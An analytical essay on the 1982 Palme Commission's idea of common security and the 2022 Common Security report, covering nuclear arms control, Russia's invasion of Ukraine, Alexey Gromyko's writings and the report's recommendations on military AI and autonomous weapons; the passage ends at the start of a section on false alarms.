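# The Common Security 2022 report and the fate of its idea after Russia's invasion of Ukraine

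## What common security meant in 1982

Common security is the view that states facing a shared danger can be safe only together with their rivals, not at their expense. The name comes from a 1982 report, *Common Security: A Programme for Disarmament*, by an international commission led by the Swedish Social Democrat Olof Palme. Its members were concerned with the danger of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. In April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Olof Palme International Center, the International Peace Bureau and the International Trade Union Confederation tried to revive the idea in a successor report, *Common Security 2022*. Whether the idea can outlast that war, or help rival states manage a newer danger such as advanced AI, depends in part on what it originally meant and whether any government acted on it.

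### The security dilemma

A government that arms for its own defence cannot prove that its motive is defensive. A rival that sees the weapons may arm in turn, which seems to confirm the first government's fears. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

The Palme Commission's report, which the United Nations later circulated in French as *Sécurité collective* (1983), described how an arms race can lead to war. When one side enlarges its arsenal, the other reads the decision as a declaration of intent and worries that a stronger opponent will be tempted to use its strength, so it matches or overtakes the first side. Tension rises, negotiation gets harder, and both sides order more weapons. In the extreme case, one side concludes that war is coming anyway and that the balance will only get worse, so it strikes first.

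Europe's missile dispute showed how one side's efforts to protect itself could threaten the other. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its old SS-4 and SS-5 missiles with the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three nuclear warheads and could reach all of western Europe. Soviet leaders could regard this as overdue modernisation, but according to the Norwegian jurist Evensen, they gravely misjudged the fear it would cause in the West. In December 1979 NATO decided to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles in western Europe, while offering to negotiate. Soviet planners then had to reckon with new missiles only minutes from Soviet territory. The decision did not reassure everyone in NATO countries. The Congressional Research Service (1983), which briefs the US Congress, reported that Belgium and the Netherlands had agreed to the programme but expressed reservations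 about taking missiles on their own soil, because many of their voters and legislators were uneasy.

The commission explained why each side could sincerely believe it was behind in the nuclear arms race, though it declined to rule on who had started it. The Soviet Union had put most of its long-range nuclear effort into land-based missiles, while the United States had spread its own across land, sea and air. They also introduced new weapons at different times, so anyone who wanted to show a dangerous gap could pick a year and a category of weapon that showed one.

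### The commission and its six principles

The commission began work in September 1980. Palme (1982), in *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*, told the UN General Assembly that the superpowers were exchanging little besides accusations at the time. Five of the commission's members had led states or governments and five more had been cabinet ministers; most were not disarmament experts. All took part in a personal capacity. They included Georgy Arbatov from the Soviet Union, the former US secretary of state Cyrus Vance, the former British foreign secretary David Owen, and Egon Bahr, an architect of West German détente policy. Others came from Nigeria, India, Mexico, Tanzania, Guyana, Indonesia and Japan. The 2022 report gives 14 members, but the 1982 report lists 17, including Palme, and notes that the French member, Jean-Marie Daillet, stopped taking part in January 1982. The commission adopted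 its report on 25 April 1982, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

The commission started by arguing that no effective defence against nuclear missiles existed or was in prospect. A country would therefore remain just as vulnerable to destruction however many warheads it added. The commission also held that nobody could win a nuclear war or keep one limited. If so, each side's survival depends on the other's restraint. The commission drew six principles from this.

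1. All nations have a legitimate right to security. People form states largely in order to be safe, the commission reasoned, and they have this claim whatever their ideology. There is a practical side too, since a rival that feels unsafe will go on arming.
2. Military force is not a legitimate way to settle disputes between nations. In the nuclear age the risks outweigh any possible gain. The commission kept the right of self-defence, and the right to help a victim of aggression under the UN Charter, but it wanted a stricter definition of self-defence because governments invoke it so freely.
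3. National policy needs restraint. When each side can destroy the other regardless, the pursuit of advantage buys no safety and keeps the arms race going.
4. Military superiority does not bring security. The commission put rough parity in its place, with allowance for geography and military tradition, and admitted that parity is partly a matter of perception. Palme pointed out the consequence: only the parties themselves can define parity, so a government that accepts the principle has committed itself to negotiate.
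5. Common security requires cuts in armaments and limits on their quality. The world held between 40,000 and 50,000 nuclear weapons, and parity at that level would leave the danger where it was. The commission wanted to begin with the weapons that each side feared most in the other's hands, as the likeliest to set off a war.
6. Governments should avoid "linkage", the practice of making arms talks depend on a rival's conduct elsewhere. Arms agreements, on this view, are no reward for good behaviour. Each side signs them because it wants to survive.

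The case behind the last principle was SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, which stalled in the US Senate after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Palme recalled that saving the treaty had seemed the most acute problem at the commission's first meeting. This principle fits least well with the rest of the report. The commission conceded that arms talks cannot get far unless the parties also seek wider political compromises, and that the two efforts must advance together. A rival's conduct therefore still limits what talks can achieve, even though the principle rules it out as a precondition. The second principle owes as much to the UN Charter as to anything about nuclear weapons.

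The commission held that nuclear deterrence could serve only as a stopgap. A supporter of deterrence could agree that war would destroy both sides and argue that the weapons therefore keep the peace, because neither side will start one. The commission replied that deterrence can fail without anyone choosing war, through a technical fault, a human error or a local conflict that spreads, and that the first failure would kill millions. The report concluded that common security "must replace the present expedient of deterrence through armaments".

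The commission did not propose to drop deterrence at once. It urged the United States and the Soviet Union to keep the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their missile defences and so left each open to the other's attack. Palme assured governments that the programme did not require them to give up basic convictions. Its steps were meant to take two to five years, and the abolition of nuclear weapons would come at some later point.

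### Neighbouring ideas of security

The missile dispute also shows where common security parts company with the ideas that people often confuse with it.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to defeat it or to inflict more harm than the attack is worth. NATO stations Pershing II missiles so that Soviet leaders will expect ruinous retaliation if they fire an SS-20. The policy works by making Soviet leaders afraid. Under common security, NATO should treat that fear as a problem for itself, because frightened governments arm and may fire early, and Moscow should take West German fear of the SS-20 just as seriously. The natural outcome is a bargain to remove both sets of missiles.

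Collective security is an arrangement in which all members promise to act together against any state that attacks another. Under such a pact, if one side used the missiles, every member would have to respond, and even the attacker's friends would have to help stop it. That requires forces that can go on the offensive. Møller, a writer on "non-offensive defence" (armed forces built to hold territory but unable to invade), saw a dilemma here. Non-offensive forces are the military side of common security, but an alliance made up only of them could not drive an aggressor out of a third country. He proposed a division of labour among states.

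The terms "common security" and "collective security" got mixed up from the start. The French text of the 1982 report uses "sécurité collective" in its title and opening chapter but "sécurité commune" in its recommendations. Palme described one proposal as a first step towards collective security. Under it, the UN would send observers and troops early to border conflicts in the Third World to prevent fighting, without judging who was in the right.

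In cooperative security, states, including rivals, reduce danger through standing institutions, transparency and agreed limits. For the missiles, this would mean exchanged inventories, inspectors at the bases and a permanent body to hear complaints. Møller treats common and cooperative security as near equivalents, and they overlap heavily, though cooperative security provides the methods for working with an enemy, which common security justifies. The commission also wanted some of these methods, including automatic devices at each power's missile bases that would alert the other to a launch.

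Human security focuses on people rather than states, and on their freedom from fear and want. It covers the danger to a family living beside a missile base, and the lack of a clinic where a government bought missiles instead. The 1982 commission came close to this idea when it objected to world military spending of about $650 billion a year, but its principles are about nations. The 2022 report made human security the first of its six principles. The Commission on Global Governance argued in *Promoting Security*, a chapter of its 1995 report, that extreme poverty, small arms and attacks on civilians by domestic factions threaten people far more than foreign aggression does. By that standard, a treaty removing every SS-20 and Pershing II missile could leave most people about as insecure as before.

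### The zone in Central Europe

The commission's most disputed proposal was to clear battlefield nuclear weapons from a strip extending 150 kilometres on either side of the line dividing Europe, with a limited number of on-site inspections at short notice. These weapons, such as nuclear artillery shells, have a short range and are meant for use against troops. Both alliances kept them close to the line, where an advancing army might overrun them, so commanders would be under pressure to fire them early.

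Critics said the zone would have little military value and that either army could quickly bring the weapons back. Palme answered the first point by saying that governments would therefore risk little by agreeing. He granted the second, but argued that the zone would still build confidence and raise the threshold for nuclear use.

A stronger objection came from NATO's own strategy. Lundin recalls that in the 1980s Western governments feared a surprise attack by larger Soviet conventional forces and relied on the option of using nuclear weapons first. Pulling those weapons back looked like giving up what made up for NATO's conventional weakness. Palme complained that people discussing the zone had missed its precondition, a negotiated parity in conventional forces. The commission wanted the Vienna talks on troop cuts, under way since 1973, to produce that agreement before the end of 1982. The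 two sides had already settled on ceilings of 900,000 men each but could not agree on how many were already there. The talks never produced a treaty. They ended quietly in 1989, as The New York Review of Books noted that year, and a new negotiation replaced them.

Governments gave the zone a poor reception. In the British parliament, Lord Belstead, a minister who had welcomed the report, was asked whether the zone was one of its most interesting proposals and replied, "No, my Lords" (Hansard, 1982). Palme became Swedish prime minister again that autumn, and his government put the idea to both alliances. Moscow responded in January 1983 by proposing its own zone, 500 to 600 kilometres wide, which would have covered nearly all of both German states, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear-free zone outlined for Europe by Soviets*. By March a hostile writer in The Spectator (1983)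 had called the plan "killed stone dead" and cited documents in the Swedish press showing that Bahr had supplied much of the wording of Sweden's note. To opponents, this made neutral Sweden's initiative look like the work of one West German party.

### Evidence of influence

The broader idea did better than the zone, at least in Moscow. In the 2022 report, the Olof Palme International Center links common security to the end of the Cold War. Its evidence is that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, cited the concept's importance in March 1986, and its only source for this is an interview with Hans Dahlgren, a former aide to Palme on the commission. Gorbachev's report to the Soviet party congress that opened in late February 1986 gives the claim about him firmer support, since he argued there that security between the two powers could only be mutual.

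It is harder to say where Gorbachev got the idea. Arbatov is one likely channel, since he headed the Soviet Academy of Sciences' institute on the United States and had sat on the commission with Vance. The two men were still cooperating in 1991, when they wrote prefaces to *Mutual Security* (Smoke and Kortunov 1991), a joint American and Soviet study. But Gorbachev had other sources. In an interview, *Sergei Blagovolin (military data), 1992* (Spencer 1992), a Soviet researcher recalled that he and his colleagues began writing papers on security for Gorbachev in November 1983, at Gorbachev's request. In *Robert Neild (nonoffensive defence), 1994* (Spencer 1994), Spencer asked Neild, SIPRI's first director and a Western advocate of defensive postures, about his effect on Soviet policy. Neild said that only somebody inside the Soviet system could tell, and wondered whether Soviet thinkers would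 have reached the same ideas by themselves.

Dahlgren goes further and says that Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev came to use almost the same words as the commission. The best-known example is their joint statement at Geneva in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. But Reagan had already used that sentence in a radio address on 17 April 1982, eight days before the commission adopted its report.

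The treaty of December 1987 that abolished the SS-20 and the Pershing II can be read as support for either common security or deterrence. It was the bargain that advocates of common security would have recommended, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States under it, which suggests that Gorbachev no longer measured safety by equal numbers. But NATO had begun deploying its missiles four years earlier, and supporters of deterrence have always said that without them Moscow would have had no reason to give up its own.

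Historians of the period tend to attribute the end of the Cold War mainly to causes other than the idea of common security. In *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, Suri emphasizes Gorbachev, Reagan, and economic and social change. In the Hoover Institution's *Introductory Essay* to a collection on the subject, the Russian arms-control scholar Alexei Arbatov dates the turn to Gorbachev's rise in March 1985 and describes a revolution from above. On either account, a commission's idea could matter only if a leader already wanted something like it.

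Barry Blechman, an American who served the Palme Commission as an expert, recalls in the 2022 report that American arms-control organisations received the commission's work well, but that the media and the political establishment paid it little attention. The political atmosphere, he says, was "the opposite of the Palme Commission". American readers could find the commission's report, which Simon and Schuster published as *Common security* (1982), with a prologue by Vance. Blechman's account deserves more weight than Dahlgren's because it counts against the case that the 2022 report was making. Most likely, common security gave a Soviet leader who wanted to escape the arms race terms that some Western politicians already used, while the American government came to the same treaty by its own route.

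## How the 2022 report was made and what it proposes

The 2022 report came from organisations that campaign for peace and workers' rights, whereas Palme's commission included five people who had led states or governments. The Olof Palme International Center runs international projects for the Swedish labour movement. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) unites national union federations from around the world, and the International Peace Bureau (IPB) is a network of peace groups that dates from 1891. Anna Sundström, the Palme Center's secretary general, writes in the foreword that the idea came from a conversation in February 2020 with Philip Jennings, the IPB's co-president. The project had little money and few staff. The Olof Palme Memorial Fund sponsored it.

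### From a conversation to a report

The project went public in June 2021. Its advisory commission met on 10 June, and four days later the Swedish prime minister, Stefan Löfven, joined an online launch seminar, according to *Common Security 2020* (2021), a notice from the Institute of Europe in Moscow, whose director sat on the commission. Common Security 2022's press release, *New global commission launched to create ‘blueprint for survival’* (2021), promised a report for the following April. The planned topics included climate change, unbalanced globalisation, crumbling disarmament treaties, the consequences of Covid-19 and the decline of democracy, but not a large war in Europe.

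Common Security 2022's *Webinars* lists six events between the June seminar and the report's publication. The August webinar dealt with the nuclear threat, and two in October covered climate and inequality. In November, Sweden's foreign minister, Ann Linde, spoke on women and security. The December webinar covered cyber attacks and military technology. At the last webinar, on 15 February 2022, nine days before Russia invaded Ukraine, speakers argued for investing in development rather than war.

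The advisory commission had eighteen members. The best known were Jan Eliasson, a former Swedish foreign minister and UN deputy secretary-general, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. The commission also included Peter Brandt, a German historian and son of the West German chancellor Willy Brandt; Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Alexey Gromyko, the Russian director of the Institute of Europe at the Russian Academy of Sciences. Several others had worked on nuclear disarmament for years, including the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt and Sergio Duarte of Brazil, a former UN high representative for disarmament.

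The American contingent was much weaker than in 1982, when a former secretary of state took part. Its two members were Sean Conner, the IPB's deputy executive director, and Anna Fendley, who chaired the ITUC's youth committee, both from organizations that published the report. The commission had a member who could explain Moscow's fears from the inside, but nobody from Ukraine or any of the former communist countries that had since joined NATO.

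Members also committed themselves to less than those of Palme's commission, which adopted its report. The 2022 members gave advice, and Sundström chaired their meetings, according to Common Security 2022's *Contact info*. The publishers noted beneath the list of names that the text did not necessarily reflect every member's views, so being listed does not show that Clark or Zhao backed any particular proposal.

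The publishers launched the report online on 21 April 2022. Common Security 2022 (2022) listed Eliasson, Löfven and the ITUC's general secretary, Sharan Burrow, on the programme. Löfven had left office by then. The International Peace Bureau's *Common Security Report 2022* (2022) page has the report in English, German, French, Spanish and Russian.

### Alexey Gromyko before and after the invasion

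Gromyko is a grandson of Andrei Gromyko, the long-serving Soviet foreign minister, and was close to the Russian government. The Institute of Europe (2022) lists him as a member of research councils attached to Russia's foreign minister and Security Council. He wrote about common security both before and after the invasion, so his writing gives some idea of what the principle meant to someone close to the government.

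In October 2021 Gromyko told the IPB's world congress in Barcelona that security was an "equal and indivisible common good" and that nobody could achieve it at the expense of others. He expected nuclear deterrence to last for quite a while, but thought that states could achieve much of common security in the meantime. He wanted more transparency, an end to dangerous military activities, and direct lines between armed forces to keep incidents from escalating. He added that Russia had already had more than its quota of wars and revolutions. Nearly all of the speech would have fit in Palme's report.

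He repeated much of this in a paper the same year, *Common Security: Can It Be Reinvented in the Context of Multilateralism?*, where he also went through NATO's June 2021 summit communiqué paragraph by paragraph and complained of its hostility. He wrote that NATO membership for Georgia and especially Ukraine was a "red line" that Russia would not permit the alliance to cross.

The warning is consistent with the rest of the paper only if "indivisible" is read in a particular way. European agreements include the principle of indivisible security, under which no state should strengthen its security at another's expense, and Russia has cited it against NATO enlargement. Moscow interprets the principle to mean that Ukraine's search for allies threatens Russia, without accepting that a Russian veto over Ukraine's alliances would threaten Ukraine.

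In the winter before the invasion, Russia demanded a legally binding promise that NATO would not expand east. Gromyko explained that this would require the alliance to revoke its 2008 decision that Ukraine and Georgia would become members. In another article for the Russian International Affairs Council, he saw several signs that diplomacy could still produce significant agreements, and blamed all sides for displaying their strength.

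On 2 March 2022, a week into the invasion, Gromyko joined an online discussion that the IPB and American peace groups had organised on diplomatic ways to end the war. Around the end of March, his institute completed a book on Europe's reaction, *The Stage of the Special Military Operation in Ukraine* (Gromyko, Aivazyan and colleagues, 2022). The book used the Kremlin's name for the war and repeated its official aims, including the "denazification" of Ukraine. In the conclusion, which he wrote, Gromyko argued that the United States was using the crisis to preserve its influence, and that the West's new approach left no shared interest in settling disputes over security. He also wrote that Russia faced a long conflict with the West and that the success of the operation was vital to Russian strategy.

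On 28 April he spoke at a webinar about the 2022 report with Zhao and the IPB's Reiner Braun, according to a Track-Blaster radio log (2022). That summer, Gromyko's *From the Incredible to the New Normal* (2022) described the fighting as a proxy war between Russia and NATO.

In early March, Russia had made it a crime to discredit its armed forces, so Gromyko, as the head of a state institute, could hardly have condemned the invasion. But the law did not require him to call its success vital. He may never have meant what he said in Barcelona, or he may have sincerely believed that no state gains security at another's expense and still supported the invasion because he thought the other side had broken that rule first. The principle needs some way to decide which state's fears justify which actions, and Gromyko did not offer one.

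### What the invasion did to the text

Parts of the report were written before the war. Its account of the 1982 report, including the claim that Palme's commission "exposed the fallacy that nuclear deterrence provides security", appears word for word in the concept paper that Common Security 2022 circulated in June 2021. The editors were still checking online sources on 29 March 2022, so they had more than a month to respond to the invasion.

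The drafters responded to the invasion in a few passages. Common Security 2022 calls it a "catastrophic breakdown in common security" and a flagrant violation of the UN Charter. It asks for a ceasefire and a peace settlement without delay, in the interests of both peoples, and for respect for the ban on the use of force and the inviolability of borders. It also says that Ukraine had become an epicentre of confrontation between Russia and "USA/NATO", which describes Ukraine as the site of a quarrel between others. In publicity for a later webinar with the former foreign minister Margot Wallström, the Olof Palme International Center called Russian aggression a reminder of what can happen when the world order fails. This misplaces the cause, or at least leaves out the most immediate one, the Russian government's decision to invade.

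The report contains nothing on Ukraine's right to defend itself, on whether other countries should send it weapons, or on the withdrawal of Russian troops. All three were pressing questions in April 2022, when Western governments were already supplying arms. The 1982 commission had expressly kept the right of self-defence and the right to help a victim of aggression, so the 2022 report contains less on the subject than the 1982 one, even though it came out during an invasion.

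These gaps weaken the call for a ceasefire most. A ceasefire on the day of the launch would have left Russian forces in control of large areas of southern and eastern Ukraine. If borders are inviolable, those forces had to leave, but Common Security 2022 does not draw that conclusion or explain whether withdrawal should come before a settlement or result from it. A coalition of unions and peace groups, with an adviser to the Russian government on its commission, might have found it hard to agree on an answer. Burrow's statement at the launch was similarly ambiguous. "We are not safe if our neighbour feels threatened," she said in the press release from the Olof Palme International Center and its partners. A Ukrainian could take this as condemning Russia's invasion, while a Russian official could take it as faulting NATO for making Russia feel threatened.

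Common Security 2022 treats the breakdown as evidence that nuclear and military deterrence had "categorically failed" to achieve peace. The war supports a narrower conclusion. No ally had promised to fight for Ukraine, and Russia did not attack the Baltic states, which are smaller and also border Russia but belong to NATO. A supporter of deterrence could say that it had held wherever a country had extended it. Opponents have a better argument, which the report comes near when it mentions Russia's nuclear threats. Those threats helped deter NATO from intervening directly, so deterrence worked, but it protected a conventional invasion and harmed Ukrainians.

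### The six new principles

Common Security 2022 replaced Palme's six principles with six new ones, which it said kept the spirit of the originals. The two sets have fewer subjects in common than that suggests.

| Subject | 1982 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to security | All nations have it | All people have it, as freedom from fear and want |
| Use of force | Not a legitimate way to settle disputes | Dialogue, conflict prevention and confidence-building must replace it |
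| Armaments | Cuts and limits on quality | Nuclear disarmament, strong limits on conventional weapons, lower military spending |
| National policy | Restraint is necessary | – |
| Military superiority | Cannot bring security | – |
| Linkage of arms talks to other events | Governments should avoid it | – |
| Trust | – | Fundamental between nations and peoples |
| Institutions | – | Cooperation, multilateralism and the rule of law are crucial |
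| New military technology | – | Regulation and law must cover it |

The change in the first line of the table matters most. In 1982 the right to security belonged to nations, so an American who accepted the principle had to grant that the Soviet state had a legitimate claim to feel safe. That concession was uncomfortable, but it distinguished the idea from ordinary appeals for peace. Few people would deny the 2022 principle that everyone should live free from fear and want, and agreeing with it requires no concession to an enemy.

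An advantage of treating security as belonging to people is that a government cannot easily use the principle to claim a veto over its neighbour's alliances, because the neighbour's citizens have the same right to security as its own. Applied to Ukraine, the new principle would favour the people under bombardment, but Common Security 2022 does not use it this way. Elsewhere the report also keeps the older idea that a state will not be secure while its counterpart is insecure. It does not explain how to reconcile the two principles when a government makes other people less secure for the sake of what it considers its own security.

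All three principles that disappeared were rules for dealing with a rival. Governments most needed to debate the rule against linking arms negotiations to political events, since in April 2022 they had to decide whether to keep negotiating about nuclear weapons with a state that was invading another. Common Security 2022 calls for the United States and Russia to resume talks on strategic stability immediately, but it leaves out the Palme commission's argument for such talks, that arms agreements are not a reward for good behaviour.

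The report's treatment of authoritarian states is another difficulty. Palme's commission recognized every nation's claim to security, whatever its ideology. Common Security 2022 also calls for countries with different systems to work together, but it describes non-democratic states as a threat to regional and global peace and names China among the countries with the lowest scores for freedom. The threat may be real, but a Chinese or Russian official would still wonder whether the drafters wanted an agreement with such governments or hoped to see them replaced.

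### Peace institutions and alliances

The report has 25 numbered recommendations, including eight on peace institutions and six on new military technology. The most prominent proposal is for a second Helsinki process in 2025. The first ended in 1975, when 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed on borders, human rights and cooperation. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) later grew out of it. Common Security 2022 also recommends building on the OSCE model in other regions, and it encourages bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to mediate between hostile states.

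In the Helsinki agreement, Western governments accepted Europe's post-war borders, as Moscow wanted, and obtained commitments on human rights in return. By 2022 Russia was trying to change borders by force. Common Security 2022 describes human rights and freedom of expression as the foundation of peace at Helsinki, although the Soviet government had liked that part of the agreement least. The report does not suggest what Russia might gain from a second round of talks that would make it want to attend.

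Common Security 2022 also proposes UN peace conferences every three years, modelled on the annual climate conferences, to review arms control treaties. Civil society would have a central role, much as unions and employers sit beside governments in the International Labour Organization. Regular meetings could keep countries talking when relations are bad. But the climate conferences are an odd model, since the report's introduction lists the inability to stop climate change among the world's failures.

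Another recommendation would give the UN General Assembly more authority over security, so that individual members could not paralyse the organisation. This is plainly aimed at the Security Council veto, which Russia had used the day after the invasion to block a resolution against it. Any change to the UN Charter must be ratified by all five permanent members, the same states that would lose power.

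The proposal for women's participation is more precise: it sets a goal of 50 percent at every level of international peace work. According to figures the report cites, women made up 13 percent of negotiators and 6 percent of signatories in major peace processes between 1992 and 2019.

Common Security 2022 ends a recommendation about regional bodies with a call to "deter the creation of new military alliances and reassess existing military alliances", and proposes cooperation based on common security as the alternative. It does not name any alliance or say who would carry out the reassessment. The recommendation could mean only that NATO's members should consider whether their policies alarm others, or it could mean that NATO should eventually be replaced. Palme's commission had accepted the existence of the two blocs and wanted them to negotiate a balance. In 2022 Russia had just attacked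 a country outside NATO, so any government on Russia's border would have asked what would protect it during the transition. The report does not address this question.

### Military spending and jobs

Common Security 2022 calls for a special session of the UN General Assembly in 2023 or 2024 to commit governments to cutting military expenditure by 2 percent a year. It cites SIPRI figures showing that the world spent almost $2 trillion on its armed forces in 2020, 2.6 percent more than the year before. A 2 percent cut from that level would free about $40 billion. Seven such cuts, one a year from 2024 to 2030, would lower annual spending by 13 percent, or roughly $260 billion.

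If all states cut military spending by the same percentage, the ratios between them would stay the same and none would fall behind its rival, but the countries with the largest budgets would keep their lead. Governments would also have to agree on how much each of them currently spends. The Vienna talks of the 1970s and 1980s stalled over how many soldiers were in Central Europe, and soldiers are easier to count than roubles or yuan in a secret budget. Common Security 2022 proposes no method of verification and no exemption for a country that is fighting off an invasion.

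The savings would pay for the UN's development goals, peacebuilding and climate-friendly jobs. A new UN institution for "just conversion" would help arms workers move into environmental and health industries. Converting jobs and technology in the weapons industry is meant to create 575 million new jobs by 2030. The report's phrase "transforming weapons into windfarms" comes from Hilary Wainwright, a writer on trade unions who spoke at the February webinar.

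This number cannot be right as a forecast of the jobs that conversion would create. It is almost three times the 207 million people whom the International Labour Organization expected to be unemployed worldwide in 2022, in a projection the report also quotes. The $260 billion saved in 2030 would come to about $450 for each job, and even the world's entire military spending would provide only about $3,500. The report contains no calculation for the figure, which looks more like a general employment target than an estimate of the effect of disarmament. Abolishing nuclear weapons would add little, since the report puts the saving at $72 billion a year, under 4 percent of military spending.

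Other recommendations in this group belong to a wider trade union programme, including a global fund for social protection, a World Social Summit in 2025, a commission on international taxation and regular contracts for more than a billion informal and platform workers. The drafters connect these to peace by arguing that inequality polarises politics, feeds nationalism and so leads to violence. They make a similar argument about the environment, noting that 11 of the 15 countries with the worst ecological threats were in conflict. But war also ruins farmland and economies, so the causation could run in either direction. Poverty and drought may help explain some civil wars, but they do little to explain Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

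### Nuclear weapons

The seven nuclear recommendations are closest to the 1982 report. Common Security 2022 calls for restoring the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the 1987 agreement that abolished the SS-20 and Pershing II missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it with a new missile, the 9M729. As a first step, the report proposes a moratorium on deploying land-based intermediate-range missiles in Europe.

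Russia had already proposed a moratorium. NATO rejected it in its June 2021 communiqué as neither credible nor acceptable, arguing that Russia had already deployed such missiles and would keep them while NATO had none. Gromyko discussed the rejection in his 2021 paper and called for a moratorium that was "multilateral and verifiable". The published recommendation includes neither condition and does not mention the disputed missile. The report treats verification as a general value elsewhere, but a ban on a particular missile depends on whether inspectors are allowed to look for it.

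Common Security 2022 also calls for every nuclear-weapon state to adopt a firm policy of no first use, a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy uses them first. Such a promise is appealing when a government is making nuclear threats to protect a conventional war, as Russia was. But it is easy to break. The Soviet Union made the pledge in June 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993. A pledge is more believable when a state changes its forces to match, for example by storing warheads away from missiles, but the report does not ask for this.

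Common Security 2022 also recommends bringing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force, starting talks on ending the production of material for warheads, and restoring the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. It encourages all states to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to possess such weapons and had 86 signatories at the time, none of them nuclear-armed. It asks the nuclear powers only to engage with the treaty and send observers, a modest request and one of the more practical in the report.

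The report is much less cautious about cuts to nuclear arsenals. It says that all nuclear-armed states should take part from the start, with priority for those that have the most warheads, and that all should stop modernising their weapons. Palme's commission had wanted to begin with the weapons that each side most feared from the other. The report also says that governments should "revisit the idea" of nuclear-weapon-free zones in Europe, the Middle East and Northeast Asia, but it gives no details. Forty years earlier, the commission's plan for Central Europe had specified the zone's width, its location and how it would be inspected.

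### How rivals would come to cooperate

According to the 1982 report, neither superpower could protect itself alone, so each had a selfish reason to negotiate, whether or not it trusted the other. Sundström and Lindh, in *Towards a New Agenda for Peace and Common Security*, still describe the idea as two sides realising that they have a common problem.

The 2022 report still applies this argument to nuclear war and extends the idea of common security to climate change, pandemics, inequality and the decline of democracy. In the missile dispute, each side was the source of the other's danger, so a bargain between the two could remove it. Climate change, by contrast, comes from everyone's emissions, and a country can benefit from other countries' cuts without making any itself. Inequality within a country may involve no foreign rival. International cooperation would help with all of these problems,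 but the reasoning of 1982 does not show why a government would choose it.

Instead of that reasoning, the drafters rely largely on trust and public pressure. Trust is a weak starting point, because the security dilemma arises when governments cannot prove they mean no harm. Public pressure is more promising. The drafters believe arms companies and other interests keep military spending high, and that unions, women's groups and peace movements can push back, as the climate movement has done. If enough workers earned their living from something other than weapons, there would be what the drafters call a vested interest in peace.

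Public pressure could change policy in Sweden or the United States, where voters can remove a government. It is much less likely to work in Russia, where the police were arresting people who protested against the war. The report cites Freedom House's finding that less than a fifth of the world's population lives in a free country. If pressure works mainly on democracies, it may persuade one side to disarm while leaving its rival free to keep arming. This is the outcome that makes governments most suspicious of peace movements. Western campaigners faced the same objection in the 1980s, and the INF Treaty became possible only when the Soviet leadership also changed course.

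A smaller set of proposals does work between governments that distrust each other. American and Russian officials can discuss their arsenals while their countries are enemies. The report would also restore the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to observe military forces. Such flights are useful because nobody has to take a rival's word. A missile moratorium with inspections would be another measure of this kind. Barry Blechman, the former expert to Palme's commission, urged readers of the 2022 report to look for such steps, writing that what could be done at once mattered even more than the overall picture. The report's call to action, by contrast, says that incremental change is not sufficient to save humanity. The report gives the workable measures no priority over a global tax commission or half a billion new jobs, so an official who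 preferred Blechman's advice would have to pick them out unaided.

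## Artificial intelligence and other new weapons in the 2022 report

Common Security 2022 discusses artificial intelligence much less than jobs or nuclear treaties. The term occurs twice in 36 pages, both times in a list. But the report makes six recommendations on new military technology, most of which concern the old danger of a nuclear war that begins by mistake. Governments have since argued over several of the same ideas in Geneva and New York, and their votes give some idea of which states would accept such limits.

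### What the drafters wrote

AI first appears in the sixth principle, where the Olof Palme International Center and its partners ask for better regulation, international law and responsible governance of new military technologies in cyberspace, outer space and "artificial intelligence". They do not explain why they put the term in quotation marks. Perhaps they doubted that the machines deserved the name, but the term appears without quotation marks later in the report, so it could be an editing slip. The principle deals with AI only as a military technology.

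The project had included AI from the beginning. Its 2021 concept paper, available on the Institute of Europe's website, listed AI among emerging threats, along with computerised warfare, drones, cyber security, and chemical and biological weapons. The drafters later dropped chemical and biological weapons from their discussion of new technology. This omission was unfortunately timed, because in March 2022, a month before the launch, scientists at a small American company reported that an AI model for finding medicines had proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours once they rewarded it for toxicity.

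The main passage comes under the heading "Militarisation". The drafters write that algorithms cannot be relied on to judge which targets are legitimate or to follow the laws of war, and that killing by algorithm without human control violates basic law and morality. They add that automation leaves less time for decisions, so that nobody may recognise a false alarm before the weapon hits. They then turn to cyber attacks on nuclear command, hypersonic missiles and weapons in space. The recommendations follow the same subjects:

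- **4.1** Ban cyber attacks on nuclear command and control, and separate the systems that command nuclear weapons from those that command conventional ones.
- **4.2** Prohibit autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack.
- **4.3** Prohibit automated nuclear command and control.
- **4.4** Prohibit attacks on early-warning satellites and the communications that carry their warnings.
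- **4.5** Strengthen the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and prevent further militarisation of space.
- **4.6** Limit hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, and set a timetable for banning them.

The project had held a webinar on these subjects on 15 December 2021. In their notice, the Olof Palme International Center and its partners asked how armed forces were using or planning to use such technologies and how to stop a new arms race. The speakers were Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist and vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control; Tarja Cronberg, a SIPRI fellow who chaired the Finnish Peace Union; Bruce Gagnon, who runs a network against weapons in space; and Michael Klare, an American professor of security studies.

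The 2022 report has an annex headed "Summary of Webinars", but it only names the speakers. Their specialities match the report's recommendations. Altmann had worked for years on autonomous weapons and Gagnon on space, and Klare had warned in 2020 against automating nuclear command. The panel included nobody from a government or a company that builds AI.

### Why automation makes false alarms more dangerous

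Common Security 2022 mentions the danger of false alarms in a single sentence and does not explain how the danger arises. Nuclear missiles are the clearest example.

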